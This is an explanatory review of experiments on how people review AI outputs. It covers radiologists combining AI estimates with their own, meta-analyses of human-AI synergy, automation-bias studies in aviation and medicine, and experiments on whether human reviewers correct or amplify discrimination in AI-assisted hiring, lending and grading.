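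Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, or odds of one to four. The AI then gives an output that is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent, and all of this evidence is new to the radiologist. The radiologist should now put the chance at 50%, but with the estimated weights would put it at only about 30%.

The AI's estimate made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and also when the radiologists had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. Underweighting can't fully explain this, because a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI's estimate too little weight would still adjust their own estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, and the AI would help a little.

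The other mistake is to count shared information twice. The radiologist and the AI assess the same X-ray, and the same shadow often influences both, so the radiologist's estimate already includes much of the AI's evidence. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI then estimates 30%. Taken alone, 30% is a warning, because it is well above 10%. But a radiologist who has already counted the shadow might have expected a higher figure from the AI, in which case 30% should be reassuring. Treating it as separate evidence would instead make the radiologist more worried.

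In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, treating the AI's evidence as separate from their own implied an adjustment in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's estimate took them about four percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25%, the implied adjustment was in the right direction and not too large, and radiologists ended up 9.5 points closer. In the rest, it was in the right direction but too large, and they ended up about three points further away, so overall the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

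Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's estimate and a cost of about $10 for a radiologist's time. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy sent 51% of cases to a radiologist when the calculation assigned a very high cost to a missed diagnosis. In most of those cases, the policy withheld the AI's estimate from the radiologist. This resembles the earlier proposal to send only doubtful cases to a reviewer, except that the reviewer usually works without the AI's answer.

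The experiment has the advantage of using trained professionals, who performed about as well as the doctors who first read the same X-rays. But its AI dates from 2019, and the results may not apply to a system that can discuss a case. Agarwal and colleagues also found that far more patients should go to radiologists with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the AI's information with their own. They leave open whether training could teach radiologists to do this. Still, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI.

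### Newer experiments with language models

The 2024 review covered few experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) fill this gap with a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (synergy, −0.35), much the same pattern as in the 2024 review.

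The synergy figure is based on a small part of this evidence, the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes it to −0.20. The difference is therefore not good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results for both augmentation and synergy. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, whereas the earlier review had found no clear effect. These comparisons are exploratory because the experiments that divided the work probably differed in other ways too.

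An automated review can misread many papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different company rechecked another 30 and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are encouraging but small. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can happen when researchers publish successes but not failures. Neither meta-analysis found clear signs of this for synergy.

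Some experiments do find synergy between people and language models. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone answered 55.5% correctly, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39% for Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that talking with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and talking with Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

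Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. People with the AI did better on average than people or the AI alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to follow the AI. This is a useful comparison for human review because many reviewers, such as recruiters who are given a score, also can't question the AI about its output.

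The contrast doesn't prove that conversation caused the difference, since the two experiments used different people, questions and AI systems. People in the conversation experiment were also using the AI to find answers rather than checking decisions it had already made. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who perform best alone are not always those who perform best with AI. An employer that promotes its best decision-makers to reviewers may therefore choose some of the wrong people.

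### What changes as AI improves

AI systems have improved much since these experiments. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

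The physicians were generalists, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that specialists or teams, who would normally handle the hardest cases, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned. More importantly for human review, these figures compare physicians alone with the AI alone, so they don't show what would happen if a physician checked the AI's diagnoses.

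They do suggest that such a check could add little to accuracy on these cases. If the physician's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the physician would be right on 36% of the cases the AI got wrong, or about six in every hundred cases overall. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then reach about 89%. The possible gain is smaller if hard cases mislead both. By the condition given earlier, review would improve accuracy only if the physician were nearly five times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

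The same figures also allow for large augmentation, because a physician who started at 36% would improve greatly by accepting most of the AI's diagnoses. A company could truthfully advertise that improvement even if the physician and the AI together did worse than the AI alone, so buyers should ask how the AI performed without a physician.

People can still help on some tasks when the AI is stronger. A physician in a clinic may notice something about the patient that nobody entered in the record, just as clinical history helped the radiologists whose AI had only an X-ray. This advantage lasts only as long as the AI lacks the information, and in Microsoft's simulation the AI could ask for it. People and AI may also do things together that neither can do alone, and the 2024 review left out such tasks because it required a score for each working alone. When an AI has the same information as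 the reviewer and makes fewer mistakes, though, existing experiments give little reason to expect a routine check to improve its average accuracy.

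## Experiments on over-trust in automated outputs

An average score for people working with AI combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Researchers who study automation bias examine the wrong outputs separately, and usually plant errors to get enough of them. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

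### Early experiments with flight simulators

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

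Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, whereas students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

The students still performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 right, so human checking added less than one correct response per 100 events.

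Pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

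### Why people rely on a system too much

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an influential explanation in a 2010 review. They argued that people with several tasks give their attention to whatever seems to need it, so they give little to a system that is usually right. In the experiments they drew on, people missed more failures of an automated monitor when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but they missed few when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, which may explain how the students followed wrong instructions with the right readings in front of them.

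Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias. Earlier work cited by Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* found it in people with only one task, especially when the output was hard to check. Their review covers 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. It doesn't estimate an average effect, and 9,000 participants come from a single study, so it is more useful for identifying causes than for measuring them.

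One cause of over-trust is the effort of checking. If an AI reports that a scan shows nothing wrong, a radiologist can verify this only by reading the whole scan, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Romeo and Conti report that in an experiment on choosing job candidates, participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. People given the same task varied a lot in how much they checked.

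Even a reviewer who makes the effort can go wrong through anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. In an experiment on judging a defendant's guilt, people were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. In another experiment, anchoring was stronger when people had less time to decide.

People may also feel that responsibility for the task is no longer fully theirs. This idea comes from research on groups, where people often try less hard when others share the work. Skitka found that students who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, and students who had relied on the aid may have described their attitude that way afterwards.

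If sharing work with a machine weakens attention, adding a second person might not restore it. Skitka reports another experiment that compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair helped watch the display while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. This is a warning for any system that relies on two reviewers, although the reviewers in Utah's acne pilot are supposed to assess each case independently. Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect either. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many of the events the aid failed to announce.

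"Over-trust" may be a slightly misleading name for this problem. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes an "overtrust" account of automation bias from a "cognitive heuristic" account, which treats it as a mental shortcut. Skitka's first experiment fits the shortcut account better. The students estimated that the aid's instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so a warning that it was unreliable would have added little to what they already believed.

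Trust does seem to matter in other studies. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how much 223 dermatologists relied on the AI. Both accounts are probably partly right.

### Whether expertise protects people

Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. But the protection is far from complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced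 radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), working in Munich, used a real AI product instead of invented suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the cases, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. These false findings affected the radiologists' diagnoses, but the most experienced radiologists were the most accurate and the most stable. Nine people are too few to show how much experience helps.

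A little knowledge of AI, as opposed to medicine, may increase over-trust. In the study with 9,000 participants, people identified aircraft with an AI's help. Those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. Romeo and Conti attribute the middle group's mistakes to overconfidence. If they are right, a short course on AI could lead some sceptical reviewers to rely on it too much.

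### A trial with physicians trained to use AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional references.

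The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which suggestions. They considered the possible diagnoses each participant listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

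The group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Looking at the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

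This is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional remedy on 72 physicians with AI training.)

The 14 points probably overstate the harm from the errors. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores above what physicians would achieve unaided. Suppose physicians would score 78% on the three altered cases without AI, 90% with correct suggestions and 62% with wrong ones. The gap between the two groups on those cases would be 28 points, but the wrong suggestions would have lowered scores by only 16. The other 12 points would be the comparison group's gain from correct suggestions. A third group with no AI would have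 separated the two effects. Dratsch's mammogram figures have the same limitation, because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones.

### Whether physicians learn that an AI is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers who see the outcome of each decision eventually notice that an AI's output is useless. Its two experiments recruited people who reported working as physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

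In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The best policy was therefore to treat everyone, but the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At those rates, the labels led to about five fewer recoveries among each physician's patients.

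Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

Because the physicians followed the AI's labels and treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates only among patients who received the drug, or deliberately treat more of the patients labelled less sensitive.

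Even that comparison would not have settled the matter, because a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and in samples that small chance can easily hide a real difference of 15 or 20 points. The researchers also hadn't said whether anyone had validated the AI. It was therefore reasonable to keep some belief in the labels, and Vinas and colleagues may be a little hard on the physicians in concluding that the physicians failed to use the evidence.

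The second experiment tested 118 physicians with a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct answer was zero. People often believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI's labels explain only the 21-point difference between the two ratings.

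These results complicate the argument by Berger and colleagues that outcome feedback would help people work with AI. The physicians had feedback after every case, far more than most reviewers get. But their decisions determined what they could learn from it, and the AI had influenced those decisions.

### Knee scans, and the errors that AI removes

Another experiment measured how often AI misled clinicians and how often it corrected them. Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with a real AI system and once without it. The order of the two rounds was random. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI completely, particularly when its displayed confidence was low.

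The clinicians were right 87% of the time alone and 96% with the AI. The researchers' breakdown of the 8,000 pairs of readings shows where the improvement came from:

| AI's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 96% |

The AI alone was right 91% of the time, so the result was synergy, which most experiments do not find. The clinicians reached the right answer on 67% of the scans the AI got wrong, and got wrong only about 0.7% of those it got right. The first rate is about 100 times the second, and by the earlier arithmetic, a ratio of only about ten is needed to improve on an AI that is 91% accurate.

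The researchers nevertheless attributed 132 of the 290 errors that clinicians made with AI (45.5%) to automation bias. They counted an error this way if the clinician had read the scan correctly alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The percentage is high partly because the AI had removed most of the other errors. Clinicians made about 1,020 errors without it.

The 45.5% may also be too high. People don't always give the same answer when they read a scan twice, so some of the 132 changes would have happened without any AI. In roughly 65 readings, clinicians changed from a wrong answer on their own to a right one after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis, which the AI's advice can hardly have caused. If ordinary inconsistency produces about as many changes in each direction, the AI's wrong diagnoses caused a net increase of about 70 errors, nearly a quarter of the total.

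Still, the clinicians were poor judges of their own reliance. They were misled most often when the AI's displayed confidence was in the lowest range, despite the warning. None of the 20 interviewed afterwards accepted that the AI had misled them. An employer therefore can't find out whether its reviewers over-rely on AI just by asking them.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if the system withheld its riskiest diagnoses, which came from 16 of the 200 scans. Misled readings would fall from 132 to 77, while corrected readings would fall only from 833 to 806. The researchers substituted the answers that clinicians had given without AI, and didn't test the estimate in a new round of reading.

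### Is the problem automation, or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also anchor on it and stop looking for alternatives. If so, an experiment in which bad AI advice lowers scores shows only that bad advice is harmful, not that people defer to machines in particular.

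To separate these explanations, researchers need a control group that receives the same wrong advice, in the same words, from a supposed human colleague. Another group with no advice would show the total harm from the wrong advice. If physicians scored 80% without advice, 70% with wrong advice from a colleague and 65% with the same advice from an AI, ten points of the loss would come from the wrong information and five from the belief that it came from an AI. If the two groups with wrong advice scored the same, the objection would be correct for that task. Qazi's trial included neither group, so its results can't rule out the objection.

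Some experiments have compared advice from AI with advice from humans, with mixed results. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 study by Gaube and others in which 265 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice from either an AI or a human. The physicians tended to follow advice from both sources, and the radiologists among them relied on the AI's advice even though they rated it lower in quality. This supports the objection that over-reliance is not specific to AI. But in a financial game with 319 players, people relied more on advice labelled as an AI's than on advice labelled as a human expert's, even when it contradicted other information they had. In a smaller study of reconnaissance photographs, 45 participants over-relied on AI teammates but not on human ones.

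The drug experiments also give some support to the objection. Vinas and colleagues had previously run the same task with internet volunteers, without saying that the labels came from an AI, and found the same pattern. The volunteers differed from the physicians in other ways, though, so this comparison is weaker than one with a proper control group. Among the physicians, neither attitudes to AI nor beliefs about this AI's reliability detectably affected how often they gave the drug. If deference to AI were the main cause, physicians who thought well of it should have followed the labels more closely.

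The objection does not easily explain the omission errors in Skitka's experiment. When the aid failed to announce an event, it gave the students no wrong information, yet they missed 41% of these events, which people without an aid almost never missed. The students seem to have relied on the aid to watch for them. They might have done the same with a human assistant who usually announced every event. The experiment with pairs didn't test this, because every pair also had the automated aid.

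A hospital's choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a colleague's wrong suggestion misleads physicians as much as an AI's does, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI may achieve less than having them reach their own diagnosis before they see any other. The hospital would also need to compare the AI's error rate with that of the colleagues whose opinions it replaces.

### What simulated cases cannot show

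Most of these experiments used written cases, old scans or invented patients. Physicians might check more carefully when a real patient could die, but they might also check less, because they have less time in a busy clinic than in an experiment. Researchers have tried to imitate higher stakes without much success. In the study of job candidates, emphasising participants' responsibility did not make them check more. In a simulated monitoring task, participants in the high-risk condition trusted an imperfect alarm more, but they knew that the danger wasn't real.

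Experiments also plant errors far more often than most errors occur in practice. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi's treatment group and in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment. Researchers have good reason to use such high rates, since an experiment with one error in 200 cases would need a huge number of participants. But the error rate largely determines whether an AI seems helpful. In the knee-scan experiment, a correct diagnosis from the AI raised clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points and a wrong one lowered it by about ten. The AI was wrong 9% of the time and prevented about 730 errors. If its effects on accuracy stayed the same, an AI that was wrong half the time would be almost useless to them.

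The effects would probably change, because people respond to how often a system fails. Someone who encounters three errors in 75 minutes has a chance to become suspicious. A physician who checks 20 outputs a day from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time will encounter about one error a week. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that this physician will pay less attention and miss a larger share of the errors, though there are fewer to miss. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overstate the total harm from automation bias but understate how likely a reviewer is to miss any one error.

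Short experiments also can't show what happens over months of use. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments used an unfamiliar AI for 60 patients, and the clinicians reading knee scans used theirs for a single round. With longer use, a radiologist might learn that a particular system often mistakes an old scar for a tumour, and check those cases closely. Or the radiologist might go months without seeing it make a mistake and stop checking for them.

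## Experiments on biased overriding of AI advice

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and override sound advice because they prefer a different result. This is most worrying where an organisation relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination. A recruiter who prefers men may accept an AI's biased recommendations of men, and may override a fair AI's recommendation of a woman.

To detect biased overriding, researchers need to know what each reviewer wanted before seeing the AI's advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected that information in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

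### The Joint Research Centre experiment

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also decided how much to repay the lender of a 100-point loan that would grow to 300 points. They could repay anything from nothing to all 300.

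The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant and showed which characteristics had raised or lowered the grade. The researchers told the professionals whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

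Before making any choices, the professionals said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and 10% said nationality was. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The professionals made little use of the AI. Even when its grades for two applicants differed by two levels, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. They would have earned more by accepting the advice:

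| Professionals and AI | Average result of applicants chosen | Average result of applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109 points repaid | – |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107 points | 115 points |
| Bankers, generic AI | 110 points | 120 points |
| Recruiters, no AI | 59 sums | – |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 60 sums | 61 sums |
| Recruiters, generic AI | 60 sums | 65 sums |

The AI did not help the professionals choose better applicants. With or without it, they did about as well as if they had picked at random from the applicants, who on average repaid 108 points and completed 61 sums.

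The advice still affected who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI gave higher grades to men and Germans, and choices moved in that direction. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that the generic AI turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The summary of the longer report also describes a bias against women, but its detailed results are worded more cautiously and show that reversal only among male professionals. The effect on nationality was clearer. Professionals with the generic AI were less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce German professionals' bias against them.

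### How reviewers can reject advice and still pick up its bias

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This can be consistent with the finding that a discriminatory AI changed the professionals' choices, because even a small influence can change the overall result if it nearly always pushes choices in the same direction.

Suppose professionals choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times and, without advice, would pick the woman 520 times. An AI recommends the man in 800 of the pairs. The professionals accept its advice without question in 100 pairs, picking the man in 80 of them, and choose as before in the other 900. They now pick the woman 488 times, so accepting the AI's advice in only one pair in ten has turned a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men.

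A figure of 55% suggests that people followed the AI's advice in about one pair out of ten. Someone who ignored the AI and chose at random would pick the better-graded applicant half the time, and following the advice that often would raise the rate to 55%.

Aversion to algorithms may not explain why the professionals used the advice so little, because they had very little to gain by following it. At the experiment's exchange rate, a recruiter would have gained about 84 cents on average by accepting the generic AI's recommendations and about 22 cents by accepting the fair AI's. The fair AI's recommendations were hardly better than random choices.

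Inattention could also produce a figure near 50%. The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them that one used gender and nationality. Perhaps they didn't consider this unfair, but some may have forgotten it. Their choices did vary with applicants' characteristics, so they weren't clicking at random. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so it can't show whether the professionals distrusted the AI in particular or would have ignored anybody's advice.

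The AI's advantage may also be smaller outside the experiment. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals later judged, and didn't test the models on a separate group. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the models look better than they would be with new applicants.

### What the professionals said about their choices

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker asked whose perspective the AI should take, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

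Professionals who put profit first have a reason to prefer a discriminatory AI whenever it predicts better. The generic AI in this experiment did predict better, since the applicants it recommended repaid more and completed more sums. But the professionals followed the two AIs equally often, so they don't seem to have acted on this reason.

In later group discussions, the professionals complained that they never learned whether the AI's advice had been right. Those in finance wanted to compare its past recommendations with what happened afterwards, and said they would trust it more if it proved effective. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Many believed they were better than an AI at judging an individual applicant's situation, especially from an interview. They could not show this in the experiment, because they saw only a score and never met the applicant.

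The participants were a few volunteers, and all the group discussions were in Italian, so the findings can suggest motives but can't show how common each one is. People may also misjudge their own behaviour. In the main experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following AI advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and rejecting it when it does not. Gaudeul and colleagues say this happened in their experiment, because professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched them.

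A recruiter can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. If the AI favours men, a recruiter who prefers men will agree with it more often than one who prefers women will, even if neither looks at the grades. A better test is whether the AI widens the gap between their choices, as it should if the first recruiter accepts its bias and the second rejects it.

The professionals mostly did not follow the AI's advice selectively. Those who said they preferred women did choose more women, but this preference had about as much effect with either AI as with none. The generic AI seems to have moved people with different preferences by similar amounts. There is some evidence of selective adherence by gender, since the generic AI moved male professionals towards male applicants more than it moved female professionals. For nationality, Gaudeul and colleagues give conflicting accounts. They first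 report that the generic AI had a larger effect on Italian professionals, and later that it had a larger effect on Germans.

The same comparison tested a more surprising worry, taken from the economist T. A. Khan, that even an unbiased AI might make discrimination worse by giving a biased person better information. Suppose a woman's work in a job would rate seven and a man's six, and a manager will hire the woman only if she seems at least two points better. With an accurate AI, the manager sees a gap of one point and hires the man. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge them as eight and five, and hire the woman.

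Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, since preferences mattered no more with the fair AI than without it. But this was a weak test, because the professionals barely used the fair AI and, in hiring, it gave them little useful information.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence more directly in the Netherlands. Their participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, the source of the prediction made no clear difference.

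Those participants were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials more alert to bias. This explanation is plausible but after the fact, so their work doesn't establish that public officials follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite another study, in which police officers were more likely to follow an AI when it matched their professional judgement.

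The police officers may have been acting sensibly. Suppose an officer and an AI each answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are right about 84% of the time when they agree, and each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. An officer should therefore have more confidence in advice that matches their own view, provided that view rests on evidence about the case. If it rests on a stereotype, the officer will feel more confident for no good reason.

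### Greek teachers and an AI's harsh marks

Unlike the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a more recent one compared how people responded to the same wrong advice when it was attributed to an AI or to a human. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of a pupil's work that already had a mark of five out of ten. They told some that an AI had given the mark and others that a colleague had.

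The mark was always wrong. In the "harsh" version, the pupil had four of the five answers right and deserved eight. In the "lenient" version, the pupil had one right and deserved two. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the proper mark.

The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", their term for the distance between the teacher's final mark and the correct one. This measure does not compare groups of pupils, and the experiment did not test for discrimination between them.

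When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the correct mark, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up about 1.6 points away, a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger for those who thought the mark came from an AI (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

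Monash University, one of the researchers' universities, announced the study under the headline *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. That headline is too broad, because teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was harsh, and they generally rated its ability below a human grader's.

That low rating also makes the result harder to explain. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers left the AI's harsh marks in place because they saw it as competent and responsible, and they estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human even when its mark was harsh. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications for those marks.

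The effect of the AI label was small compared with the errors that teachers left in place under either label. The original mark was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it corrected only a little over half of that error. This partly supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Because every teacher saw an original mark, the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

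The teachers may also have preferred to be generous. When a colleague's mark was too high, their own final marks were about 1.9 points off the correct one, compared with 1.4 when it was too low. If so, the AI label made them less willing to act on that preference when a pupil deserved a better mark.

### Using human review against discrimination

The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives reason to doubt that reviewers will correct a biased AI once they know about the bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations. The professionals with the generic AI had better information than most real reviewers get, because they could see how much each applicant had gained or lost for gender and nationality. They could have discounted those grades, but followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They also had no financial reason to correct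 it, since their pay depended on choosing applicants who performed well.

Making the AI fair helps, but the final decisions can still be unfair if reviewers override its advice more often for one group than another. Suppose a fair tool recommends 500 men and 500 women for interviews, and reviewers override 4% of its recommendations for men and 12% of those for women. The employer then interviews 480 men and 440 women. An auditor who tested only the tool would find nothing wrong, and the overall override rate of 8% would look harmless. To find the problem, the auditor has to compare the override rates for men and women, then read some of the files to see whether the reviewers had good reasons for their overrides.

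EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. Its experiment supports checking final decisions, but it didn't test whether either measure reduces discrimination.

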